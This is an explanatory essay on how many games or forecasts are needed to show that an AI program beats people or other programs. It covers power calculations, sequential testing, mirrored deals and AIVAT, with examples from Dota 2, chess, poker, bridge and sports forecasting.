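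Berner and colleagues write that winning one showmatch does not prove a broad understanding of the challenges people can pose. To test this, OpenAI let the public play against the program from 18 to 21 April. The program played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 (99.4%). In 3,140 of those wins, the people abandoned the game, sometimes before it had properly begun. Excluding those games, the program won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams accounted for its 42 losses, so at least one team beat it more than once.

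These games measure very precisely how the program did against members of the public who chose to play it, but they don't measure its chance of beating OG, and more public games wouldn't have either. Both the public games and the final also used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of its 117 characters, called heroes.

OpenAI retired the program from competition that month, so it never built a later record like those that settled the question in chess and Go. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still describes its play as superhuman, and the 12 straight wins reasonably support that description for the restricted game. By June 2019 OpenAI had also trained a second agent that beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games, so the method could clearly produce a stronger player.

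### Evidence from the moves

Counting only wins leaves out most of the evidence. A game of Go can last more than 200 moves, and a strong player can learn a lot from them. The doubling limit does not apply to moves. If a certain move is 20 times as probable from a superhuman player as from one equal to the champion, seeing it multiplies the odds that the player is superhuman by 20, whoever wins the game. Hassabis cites AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee as the single creative play that demonstrated the potential of AI.

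It is hard to judge a machine's strength from its moves. The people judging a champion's opponent are usually weaker than the champion, and even the champion can misjudge a move. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue played a quiet bishop move instead of taking a chance to win material. Kasparov thought the move too sophisticated for a computer and suspected that a person had intervened. Later in the game, Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square and gave Kasparov a chance to draw, but he missed it and resigned. Experts who judged the machine by the bishop move would have rated it far higher than those who judged it by the king move.

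Stronger programs can now be used to judge play better. *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, an informal forum post by JBNielsen, used a later chess program to rate the moves in both matches. It rated Deep Blue slightly higher than Kasparov for 1996, 2713 to 2661, although Kasparov had won 4–2. Most of that lead came from the first game, where Deep Blue was rated 3123 and Kasparov 2168. JBNielsen warns readers not to take the exercise too seriously, and the gap in that one game shows that ratings based on moves can also depend heavily on luck in a short match.

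The margin of victory can also mislead. Ke Jie lost his first game to AlphaGo by half a point, the smallest possible margin in Go. But AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning and would give up points to make a win safer, so the score greatly understated the gap. In StarCraft, good decisions are hard to separate from fast, precise control. AlphaStar made fewer actions per minute than its opponents on average, but DeepMind acknowledged that its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's.

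A program's estimate of its chances can also help to explain a result. In August 2018 OpenAI Five played three games against a team of strong players, most of them former professionals. OpenAI (2018) published the program's estimate for each game once the teams had chosen their heroes. The estimate was 95% in the first game and 76.2% in the second, and the program won both. For the third game the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for the program. The estimate fell to 2.9%, and the program lost.

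Three games are too few to tell whether those estimates were accurate. If they were roughly right, the loss is almost no evidence about how good the program was when it could choose its own heroes, even though it counts as much as either win in the 2–1 score.

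## How many games a claim needs

Organisers who want a conclusive match can first choose the smallest advantage worth detecting, then work out how many games would usually reveal it.

### The power formula

Suppose a program plays n games, with no draws, against an opponent of equal skill. Its share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50% about 5% of the time. The organisers call any result beyond that distance significant.

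Now suppose the program is better and has a win probability p. In 20% of matches, its measured share of wins will be more than 0.84 standard errors below p. For 80% power, p must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

p − 0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives the number of games:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/(p − 0.5)²

The table also gives each advantage in Elo points. A 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. A player who wins with probability p therefore has an advantage of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points.

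| Win probability | Elo gap | Games for 80% power | Share of wins needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 | 31 | 68% |
| 70% | 147 | 49 | 64% |
| 60% | 70 | 196 | 57% |
| 55% | 35 | 785 | 53.5% |
| 51% | 7 | 19,622 | 50.7% |

Halving a program's advantage quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. If the program wins 60% of its games, the test takes 196 games, or seven weeks for a champion playing four a day, and would still miss the difference one time in five. Reducing that to one time in ten would take 263 games.

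The formula is an approximation and is inaccurate for very short matches. In six games without draws, only a 6–0 sweep is statistically significant, and a program would need about a 96% chance of winning each game to have an 80% chance of a sweep.

### What draws do

A draw counts as half a point, which is close to each player's average score per game when the players are well matched, so draws reduce the variance. If equal players draw a share d of their games, the variance per game falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − d).

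Stockfish's developers, whose chess program is far stronger than any person, give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. They call this a convincing win that still means only a small Elo difference. The score is 58.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 Elo points, and it is four standard errors above 50%. The same score in 100 games without draws would be less than two standard errors above 50%, and so not significant.

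Draws do not make matches shorter, however, because they also pull the expected score toward 50%. Suppose an AI wins 60% of the games that have a winner. If two-thirds of all games end in draws, its expected score is only 53.3%, and the match needs about 588 games. A winner emerges in 196 of them, the same number as in the table. Counting only wins and losses is therefore simplest when draws are common.

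An Elo gap may also change greatly with the test conditions. Stockfish's *Useful data* compares versions 17 and 14 of the program at the same time limit. Version 17 was 164 points stronger when games began from positions that favoured one side, but 72 points stronger from more balanced positions, which led to more draws.

### Games that count for less than one

The formula assumes that the games are independent. Two programs that always choose the same move in the same position will replay the same game if they start from the same opening, so 100 such games contain as much information as one. Usually the overlap is only partial. If the games come in groups of m, and results in the same group have a correlation of r, the effective number of games is

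n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

With 200 games spread over 20 openings, ten games each, even a correlation of 0.1 between games that share an opening reduces the effective number of games to 105. Organisers can benefit from a shared opening by having the players swap sides and play it again.

Repeated games against the same opponent have a similar problem if the claim is about a whole class of people. Suppose an AI's win probability varies between professionals with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If it plays only five of them, the standard error of its average win rate against professionals cannot fall below 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, however many games each one plays. With 785 games, each against a different professional, the standard error would be 1.8 points.

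If you pool games from before and after a model update, as in the record of OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 program, the average may not describe either version.

### Stopping when the AI is ahead

The formula also assumes that the organisers fix the number of games in advance. Suppose instead that they plan 20 games against an equal opponent, check the score after every game, and stop to declare the AI better as soon as the score passes an ordinary test. As in the five-game match, a score passes if an equal program would do at least that well less than 5% of the time. The first scores that pass are 5–0, 7–1, 9–2, 10–3, 12–4 and 13–5.

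An equal program starts 5–0 in one match out of 32, or 3.1% of the time. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight games, five reach 7–1 without starting 5–0, which adds 2.0%. The other four scores, counted the same way, add 1.2%, 1.6%, 0.9% and 1.1%. In total, the organisers make a false claim 9.9% of the time. If they had played all 20 games and tested once, they would have needed a score of 15–5, which an equal program reaches 2.1% of the time.

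The risk of a false positive grows with the number of times the results are checked. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson showed that checking the data from a medical trial ten times raises a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, according to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies with 100 checks and got false positives in 37.6% of them. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the rate can reach 100% if there is no limit on the amount of data. Organisers who kept adding games and checking the results could therefore eventually find a statistically significant difference between any two equal players.

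One remedy is a stricter threshold. McPherson found that requiring a significance level of 1.07% at each of the ten checks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The organisers have to choose the number of checks beforehand.

Another option is to use likelihood ratios. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains that a stopping rule makes some results more likely to appear, but equally so under both hypotheses, so the ratio does not change. A 13–5 score favours a 70% win probability over 50% by about 6.2 to 1, whether the organisers planned 18 games or stopped there because they liked the score. This works only if they chose the 70% in advance. If they pick the most favourable win probability after every game, they can eventually get a ratio as large as they like.

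### The sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that people can safely check after every game. The sequential probability ratio test adds up the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and stops when the total reaches a limit. For a test of whether an AI wins 50% or 60% of its games, it works like this:

1. Before the match, fix the two hypotheses and the error rates, here 5% each way. Start the total at zero.
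2. After each win, add ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182. After each loss, add ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.223.
3. If the total reaches +2.94, stop and accept 60%. If it reaches −2.94, stop and accept 50%.
4. Otherwise, play another game.

The limit is ln(0.95/0.05), or ln 19. Any sequence of results that reaches the upper limit is at least 19 times as probable for a 60% player as for an equal player. A 60% player reaches that limit about 95% of the time, so an equal player reaches it at most about 95%/19, or 5%, of the time. Checking the results often does not raise this figure, because the calculation covers every point at which the match could stop.

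AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol would have brought the total to only 0.51. Master, a later version, would have passed the limit after the 17th of its 60 straight wins.

If either hypothesis is exactly right, this test takes about 130 games on average. A fixed-length match with the same error rates would need 271. If the AI's true win probability is about 55%, halfway between the two hypotheses, the average rises to about 213. An individual match can last much longer and has no guaranteed end, which makes the test awkward to use with a human champion.

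Researchers have also begun to use sequential methods to test AI models on benchmarks. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) cut the work of scoring models by 80% by stopping once the confidence interval was within 2.5 points either way. The reduction is smaller when models have similar scores, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that telling them apart may take almost the full benchmark.

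The choice of hypotheses greatly affects the length of the test. The developers of Komodo, another chess program, tried the test on two versions, one of which searched a little deeper. They used Stockfish's settings at the time, which were meant to distinguish a loss of 1.5 Elo points from a gain of 4.5. The test stopped only after the deeper version had 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, when its lead was more than seven times the usual margin of error. Linscott, in *sprt and margin of error*, replied that the settings were for detecting small improvements and that a larger expected gap called for different ones. Similarly, an AI that wins 75% of its games would need about 300 games to pass a test of 51% against 50%, but only about 20 to pass a test of 75% against 50%.

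### How Stockfish tests small changes

Stockfish's developers test nearly every change to the program this way. Volunteers lend their computers to a system called Fishtest, which plays the changed version against the current one. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes two stages. The first gives each side 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move, and the second gives six times as much. A change normally has to pass both, and developers should never stop a standard test early.

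The first stage tests a gain of 2 Elo points against no gain, and the second tests 2.5 points against 0.5, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Both use limits of ±2.94. The points are "normalized" Elo, which Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* defines so that the expected length of a test does not depend on how often the programs draw. A change that makes no difference has a 5% chance of passing the first stage and a smaller chance of passing the second, so it passes both less than once in 400 attempts.

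Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records a change accepted in February 2026 after 89,472 games in the first stage of testing and 95,880 in the second. In the first stage, the changed version won 23,291 games, lost 22,895 and drew the rest. It scored 50.2%, which is an advantage of about 1.5 ordinary Elo points. By the power formula, detecting an advantage that small would take about 400,000 games if none were drawn. Draws, and playing each opening twice with colours reversed, remove about three-quarters of the variance, which reduces the number to about 106,000.

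Even with these precautions, the measured gains of accepted changes are too high on average, because good luck helps a change pass. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that the program's total progress will typically be less than the sum of those gains. The FAQ also limits developers to about four or five tries at the same idea. With five tries, a useless change would have a 23% chance of passing the first stage at least once.

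No person could play tens of thousands of games, but few claims about AI and people depend on a gap of 2 Elo points. Developers of weaker chess programs expect larger improvements, so they often test whether a change gains 10 points or none. That gap is five times as wide, so the test needs only about one twenty-fifth as many games.

### Showing that two sides are equal

As the five-game match showed, the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that two sides are equal. Ten games are hardly better than five. Without draws, a score has to be at least 9–1 to be significant, and a program that wins 70% of its games does that well only 15% of the time. A 5–5 tie is also weak evidence of parity, because the 95% Wilson interval for the win rate runs from 24% to 76%.

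An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption, so the two sides are presumed to differ until the results show otherwise. The organisers first decide how large a difference would matter, for example a win probability outside the range 45% to 55%. They then run two tests, one against the hypothesis that the AI's win probability is 45% or less, and one against the hypothesis that it is 55% or more. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the organisers can claim that the AI's win probability is within five percentage points of even. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%.

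If the players are exactly equal and never draw, the test needs about 856 games for 80% power. With fewer than 271 games, it cannot succeed even if the score is level, because the interval is wider than the margin. With a margin of 10 points on each side, these figures fall to 214 and 68.

Patra and Jha stress that researchers must fix the margin in advance. Otherwise, someone who sees a 10–10 score could choose a margin of 20 points and declare the players equivalent. A long match can show both a significant difference and equivalence. If an AI wins 51% of 20,000 games, it is almost certainly better than its opponent, but still well within five points of it.

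The organisers need only the test against 45% to claim that an AI is at least as good as its opponent, which takes about 620 games if the two are equal. Stockfish's developers use a sequential version of this test when they simplify the program's code, because they accept simpler code that brings no gain. Their test compares a loss of 1.75 normalized Elo points with a gain of 0.25. One simplification passed the first stage of testing after 517,472 games with 304 more losses than wins (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422*, 2026). Another change failed the same kind of test after 376,800 games with 679 more losses than wins, but the developers accepted it after it passed with longer thinking times (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*, 2026).

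## Designs that take luck out of a match

Few champions would agree to play the hundreds of games that many of these tests need. Organisers can get more evidence from fewer games by giving both sides the same luck, or by estimating the luck and subtracting it.

### The same deals for both sides

Suppose two players each play 100 deals of a card game, and each player's score on a deal has a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the difference between their scores on one deal is

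2σ²(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. If the players get different deals, ρ is zero and their variances add up. If they get the same deals, a good hand raises both scores and a bad hand lowers both, so part of the luck cancels.

Suppose each player's score has a standard deviation σ of 10 points a deal, and the true gap between the players is 2 points a deal. If they play different deals, the variance of the difference is 200 and the standard error over 100 deals is √(200/100), or 1.4 points, so the gap is 1.4 standard errors. If they play the same deals and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 40 and the standard error to 0.63 points, so the gap is 3.2 standard errors. Players with different deals would need 500 deals each to reach the same standard error. The same formula applies when entrants in a forecasting tournament answer the same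 questions.

Bridge clubs have long used duplicate bridge to reduce the luck of the deal. Several tables play the same deals, and each pair competes against the pairs that held the same cards at other tables. In two-player poker, organisers can deal each hand twice and swap the players' cards the second time. A program's total over both hands is then what it won with one set of cards minus what its opponent won with the same cards, which is a paired difference.

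A mirrored match against people needs two human players in separate rooms, because one person playing both sides would remember the cards. Mirroring cancels only some of the luck, because the same cards lead to different situations once the players bet differently.

Chess has no cards to deal, but White has an advantage from moving first. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had each pair of language models play 40 games, with each model playing White in 20. Replaying each opening with colours reversed, as Stockfish's developers do, also cancels any advantage the opening gives one side.

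### Margins instead of wins

Counting wins ignores the margin of each game. If the margins follow a bell curve and one player's average lead is a tenth of the standard deviation, that player wins 54% of games. Detecting this advantage with 80% power takes about 1,240 games if the organisers count only wins, but about 780 if they average the margins.

This works only if the players are trying to maximise the margin, as poker players usually are and AlphaGo was not.

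### How AIVAT subtracts luck

Suppose the betting in a poker hand is over, and a player has a 70% chance of winning 100 chips and a 30% chance of losing 100. The player's average result is a gain of 40 chips. An analyst can remove the luck by subtracting 60 chips after a win or adding 140 after a loss, which gives a corrected result of 40 in both cases.

Earlier in a hand, the analyst has to estimate what each position is worth, perhaps poorly. Suppose the estimates are 80 chips after a good card and −80 after a bad one, when the true values are 100 and −100. The estimated average before the card is 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 80, or 32. The correction is 32 − 80 = −48 after a good card and 32 + 80 = 112 after a bad one. The corrected results are 52 and 12, which still average 40 over many hands. The poor estimates leave some luck in the results but do not favour either side.

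*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) extended this idea to the program's own random choices. Good poker players have to be unpredictable, so a program might bluff 30% of the time in a certain position. Its developers know that probability, so they can treat the decision to bluff like the turn of a card. AIVAT also averages over all the private cards the program could have held, weighting each possible hand by its probability given the program's bets. This is fair because the opponent could not see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever hand the program held. AIVAT does not correct for the opponent's random choices when their probabilities are unknown.

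The usual unit in poker is the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. In a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 13.0 to 4.0 big blinds a hand, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation to 10.6, partly because Burch and colleagues used rough estimates that did not distinguish between most cards.

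### The disputed match against Claudico

In 2015 four of the world's best players at two-player no-limit Hold'em faced Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. They played 80,000 hands and finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual win rate at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands. According to the encyclopedia article *Claudico*, the organisers mirrored the hands between paired players, and the rules called for a draw if the final difference was not statistically meaningful.

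*Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), the university's announcement, called the result a statistical tie because the lead was not quite significant. Tuomas Sandholm, who led Claudico's development, also called it a draw. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, smiled and shook his head, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015).

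After 42,100 hands, the professionals led by 626,892 chips. Crowe (2015) reported in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* that a lead of around 600,000 was significant. The effect of luck on a chip total grows with the square root of the number of hands, so if the threshold was 600,000 at that point, it would have been about 827,000 after 80,000 hands. The professionals' lead could therefore have been significant halfway through but not at the end, even though it had grown.

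Sandholm was right that the professionals' lead was not statistically significant, but "tie" is a poor description of the result. A lead just short of significance at the usual 5% level implies a standard error of about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. The 90% confidence interval for the professionals' advantage then runs from about 1 to 17, so the match was far from showing that the two sides were equal. The result favours "the professionals were better" over "the two sides were equal" by up to about 7 to 1.

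The lead was also uneven across the players. *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) lists Bjorn Li as 529,033 chips ahead and Jason Les as 80,482 behind after 20,000 hands each. Counting winning days instead of chips would have weakened the evidence. The professionals came out ahead on nine of 13 full days, according to the Los Angeles Times, and equal players would do at least that well 13% of the time.

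### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

The table gives each program's margin in big blinds per 100 hands. The standard errors for Claudico, DeepStack and Libratus are estimated from the reported results.

| Match | Hands | Program's margin | Standard error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | −9.2 | about 5 | Professionals probably better |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 44,852 | +49 | under 12, or under 2 with AIVAT | Program clearly better |
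| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | +14.7 | about 4 | Program clearly better |
| Pluribus, 2019, raw chips | 10,000 | −7.0 | 8.8 | Undecided |
| Pluribus, 2019, AIVAT | 10,000 | +4.8 | 2.5 | Program probably better |

DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries. ZME Science reported that it won by 49 big blinds per 100 hands, and *DeepStack*, a page from the Alberta research institute Amii, put the result more than four standard errors above zero even without AIVAT's correction for luck. AIVAT mattered more for the individual matches. Eleven players completed the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a significant margin. In raw chips, a match of that length would have a standard error of roughly 45 big blinds per 100 hands, almost as large as DeepStack's overall margin, but AIVAT cut it to about 7.

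Libratus, Claudico's successor, had a closer but more demanding contest against four players whom *DeepStack* (2017) describes as specialists in the two-player game. Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead. Its developers called the victory statistically significant, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. If each hand involved as much luck as in the Claudico match, the lead was almost four standard errors.

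Pluribus played at tables with five professionals and lost chips overall. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, report both this raw result and the AIVAT estimate, and write that AIVAT showed the program was superhuman. AIVAT reduced the uncertainty as much as playing about 12 times as many hands would have, but the corrected margin is still only 1.9 standard errors above zero. That is enough to pass a one-sided test for a win by the program, but it narrowly fails a two-sided test. The evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents is about as strong as the evidence that the professionals were better in the 2015 match, which the organisers called a tie.

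### Language models at the poker table

Most poker contests for language models since 2025 have pitted them against one another or against specialised bots, often for too few hands to separate skill from luck. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that OpenAI's o3 finished first of nine models in the 2025 PokerBattle tournament, with a profit of $36,691. It won 48 big blinds per 100 hands over about 3,800 hands, nearly ten times a strong professional's usual rate. Weak opponents may explain some of this, and luck probably does too. Rocking Robots quotes an analyst who considered 3,800 hands too few for firm conclusions.

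*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) gave each model only 100 hands against Slumbot, an older champion bot. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 2.3 big blinds a hand more than GPT-5. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds a hand from luck, the standard error of that difference is about 1.8, so the result is weak evidence that Qwen3-4B plays better. *Poker Arena* (2026) seated seven models together for 1,000 hands, split into 50 short tournaments. Claude Opus 4.6 finished first, about three standard errors above break-even, while Grok 4 finished second, just over one standard error above.

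Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker training company GTO Wizard, had models play 5,000 hands each against the company's own superhuman bot. In raw chips, GPT-5.4 won 29 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6 won 21, so both appeared to beat it. When the results were adjusted for luck with AIVAT, the two models had lost 17.8 and 20.4 big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors of 3.7 and 4.4. Even the adjusted results are too imprecise to rank the best models. GPT-5.3 lost 16.0, which is 1.8 less than GPT-5.4, but the standard error of that difference is 4.8.

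In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave models written advice from poker experts, selected for each position, and tested them against the same bot. With the advice, GPT-5.5's losses fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, a little over two standard errors. Claude Opus 4.7's losses fell by a similar amount, from 17.0 to 8.7, but its result with the advice was so uncertain that the improvement could easily be luck.

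Game Arena has a far larger sample. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play 20,000 mirrored hands per pair, or 900,000 in total. GPT-5.2 was clearly first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, although some of the models below it were too close to separate. Grok 4 beat only three of its nine opponents but came third on chips because it won very heavily against weak ones. Ranking the models by average margin therefore gave a different order from ranking them by the number of opponents they beat.

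The samples in Game Arena and the GTO Wizard tests are large enough to tell many of the models apart and to show that most of them lose to a strong bot. No people played in either, so the results don't show whether a language model can beat professionals.

### When poker skill outweighs luck

The ten models' win rates in Game Arena had a standard deviation of 39 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.39 a hand. If luck has a standard deviation of 13 big blinds a hand, as in the AIVAT simulations, skill matters as much as luck after (13/0.39)², or about 1,100, hands. Without GPT-5 mini, which lost far more than any other model, the estimate is about 3,400.

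Professionals are probably much closer in skill. If their win rates had a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, it would take about 68,000 hands, more than three times as many as each professional played against Claudico. AIVAT would reduce that to about 6,600.

### NooK and the eight bridge champions

In March 2022 the French company NukkAI held a two-day contest in Paris between its bridge program, NooK, and eight world champions. Imperial College London's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* describes a contest of 800 deals, split into 80 sets of ten. NooK and the champions played the same deals against the same kind of robot opponents, and each controlled their partner's cards as well as their own.

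NooK won 67 of the 80 sets, according to ZME Science (2022). If the sets were independent and none were tied, Wilson's 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 74% to 90%. The interval may be too narrow for champions in general, because only eight played. But luck is very unlikely to explain the result.

The main objection is that the contest left out much of bridge. A normal deal begins with bidding, in which partners exchange information and settle on a contract, the number of tricks one side must try to win. The organisers fixed the contract in advance, so NooK and the champions only had to play the cards. In Fortune (2022), Noam Brown, a researcher at Meta who helped build Libratus and Pluribus, called bidding the hardest part. He also objected that playing with adaptable humans is much harder than playing with a fixed bot.

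Fixed contracts and robot opponents gave both sides nearly the same problem on every deal, which made the comparison precise. They also limited the claim to card play against those robots.

### Where correction fails

AIVAT can work with poor estimates of what positions are worth, but it needs the right probabilities. If the analyst in the earlier example thinks the chance of a good card is 80% when it is really 70%, the corrected results average 56 chips instead of 40, and playing more hands doesn't remove the error. These probabilities are easy to calculate for a shuffled deck but much harder to know for a football match or an election.

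AIVAT is also much less effective without the program's own probabilities. Kim and Sandholm did not have them for Pluribus, so they could correct only for the cards. One standard method reduced the standard error only from 88 to 85 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Another, trained on fewer hands, raised it to 99.

An analyst who chooses the value estimates after seeing the results can also produce almost any conclusion. Kim and Sandholm showed this with the 10,000 Pluribus hands. One set of estimates made Pluribus and all 13 professionals big winners at once, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. For each player, they also found estimates that "proved" the player had won and others that "proved" the player had lost. They recommend fixing the estimates before looking at the match data.

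None of these methods can remove the effect of a person's bad day. Mirrored deals cancel only luck that both sides share, and only the human gets tired. If a champion's win rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, the standard error of a one-day match cannot fall below 5, no matter how many hands the champion plays. Spreading the match over 20 days lowers that limit to about 1.1, but only if good and bad days are independent. Long matches may also wear people down. Near the end of the Claudico match, Dong Kim, one of the professionals, told the Los Angeles Times, "We all just want to wrap up."

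## How many sports predictions separate two forecasters

Nobody knows the true chance that one soccer team will beat another, so the luck in a sports forecaster's record has to average out over many matches.

Suppose a home team has a 70% chance of winning. Forecaster A says 70% and forecaster B says 90%. B's forecast looks better whenever the home team wins, which happens seven times in ten, even though A has the probability right.

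### Grading a probability

The simplest way to compare A and B is to count correct picks, but both pick the home team, so they would stay tied however many such matches they forecast. A scoring rule instead grades the stated probability against what happened. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the Brier score is

(q − x)²

where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. When the home team wins, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.01. When it loses, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.81. Over many matches A averages 0.21 and B averages 0.25, so the better forecaster comes out ahead in the end. After ten matches, though, B still has a 15% chance of leading and a 23% chance of being exactly level.

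Soccer has three results, so the Brier score adds up the squared errors for the win, the draw and the loss, and then halves the total. (Some authors skip the halving.) The logarithmic score uses only the probability of the result that occurred:

−ln(q)

Under both rules, forecasters get their best average score by stating what they really believe. *How Do You Grade a Forecast?*, a post about the 2026 World Cup, gives the example of a match that Spain unexpectedly drew. The betting market had given Spain an 89% chance of winning and a draw 7%, while a statistical model called PELE had given a draw 11%. With the halving, the market's Brier score was 0.84 and PELE's was 0.78. If Spain had won, the market's score would have been almost perfect.

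The logarithmic score also measures evidence. The draw was 11/7, or about 1.6, times as probable under PELE's forecast as under the market's. This number is called a likelihood ratio, and adding up the differences in logarithmic score over many matches gives the logarithm of the combined ratio. If one forecaster gives the actual results 2% more probability than another on average, the combined ratio after 100 matches is 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7 to 1 in that forecaster's favour.

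A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. *Who has the best probabilities?* describes this happening in a prediction contest at the University of York's mathematics department, where some players put 100% on one outcome near the end. Its author, Niall MacKay, blames the prize. If only the winner gains anything, a player in third place with a few matches left does better by exaggerating their probabilities than by reporting them honestly. He recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance.

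### How many matches a scoring rule needs

If the true probability is p, a forecaster who says q has an average Brier score (q − p)² worse than one who says p. An error of 10 percentage points therefore adds only 0.01 per match to the score. In an evenly balanced match, luck moves the difference between the two scores by 0.1, ten times as much. MacKay calculates that the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of leading after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400.

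The table extends his example to other errors. It assumes that every match is a 50–50 contest without draws, and that one forecaster always says 50% while the other is always wrong by the same amount.

| Error | Average cost per match | Chance the worse forecaster leads after 100 matches | Matches for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 2% | 196 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 16% | 784 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 31% | 3,136 |
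| 2 points | 0.0004 | 42% | 19,600 |

Real contests are harder than this because no forecaster is perfect. Suppose one is typically wrong by 8 points and the other by 10, and their errors are unrelated. The better one gains only 0.0036 a match, so detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 10,000 matches.

Separating two forecasters takes many more matches if we count correct picks instead of comparing Brier scores. Suppose the favourites' true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 80%. One forecaster knows these chances exactly, and the other is wrong by 10 points in a random direction. They pick different winners in only one match in six, and the better forecaster is right in 55% of those. Detecting that advantage takes about 785 disagreements, or 4,700 matches. The Brier score would need about 690 matches.

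The choice of scoring rule matters, though less than having one. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, compared the Brier and logarithmic scores with the ranked probability score, which is popular in soccer research. The ranked score gives partial credit for near misses, treating a draw as closer to a home win than an away win is. Wheatcroft tested how often each rule identifies a perfect forecaster using a given number of matches.

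In one of his examples, both forecasts give the home team a 60% chance of winning. One gives 25% to a draw and 15% to an away win, and the other reverses those two numbers. Either forecast may give the true probabilities in any given match, and the perfect forecaster always knows which one does. With these probabilities, the Brier and logarithmic scores need about 110 matches to have a 95% chance of favouring the perfect forecaster, while the ranked score needs about 170. After a home win, the ranked score is better for whoever gave the draw a higher probability, which adds noise because a home win gives no information about whether a draw or an away win was more likely.

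Wheatcroft then took probabilities from bookmakers' odds on tens of thousands of English league matches and used them to simulate the results. When the two forecasts were very similar, the perfect one came out ahead most often under the logarithmic score, followed by the Brier score and then the ranked score. With larger differences, the logarithmic score usually kept its advantage and the other two were about equal. All of these tests included a perfect forecast, so they don't show which rule is best for choosing between two flawed ones, as every real contest requires.

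The 64 matches in the York contest for the 2010 World Cup were too few to identify the best forecaster with confidence. MacKay won with an average Brier score of 0.298, compared with 0.333 for always giving each result a probability of one third. He led second place by 0.002, but by his own rule of thumb a winner needs a lead of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster. He concludes that he probably got lucky. Positions throughout the ranking were reliable only to within three to five places either way.

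### A three-game lead over the betting market

In November 2026 Crystl Labs, the company behind the free prediction service CrystlQuant, announced that its model had beaten the betting market. Its *Over 983 Games, CrystlQuant Named More Winners Than the Market* (2026) reports that the model named 632 winners (64.3%) across six competitions, while the market's favourite won 629 times (64.0%).

The post correctly points out that games on which both named the same team cancel out, so the comparison depends on the games that only one side got right. Crystl Labs does not say how many there were, but its results by sport imply at least six games that only the model got right and at least three that only the market did. The model was one game ahead in the NBA, three in the NHL and two in the Premier League, and three behind in college football.

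If the model and the market were equally good, each of these games would be a coin toss. The table shows how often the model would then lead by three or more by chance, and how many games in total would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of three in 983.

| Games only one side got right | Split | Chance of such a lead between equals | Total games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6–3 | 25% | about 7,700 |
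| 49 | 26–23 | 39% | about 42,000 |
| 99 | 51–48 | 42% | about 85,000 |

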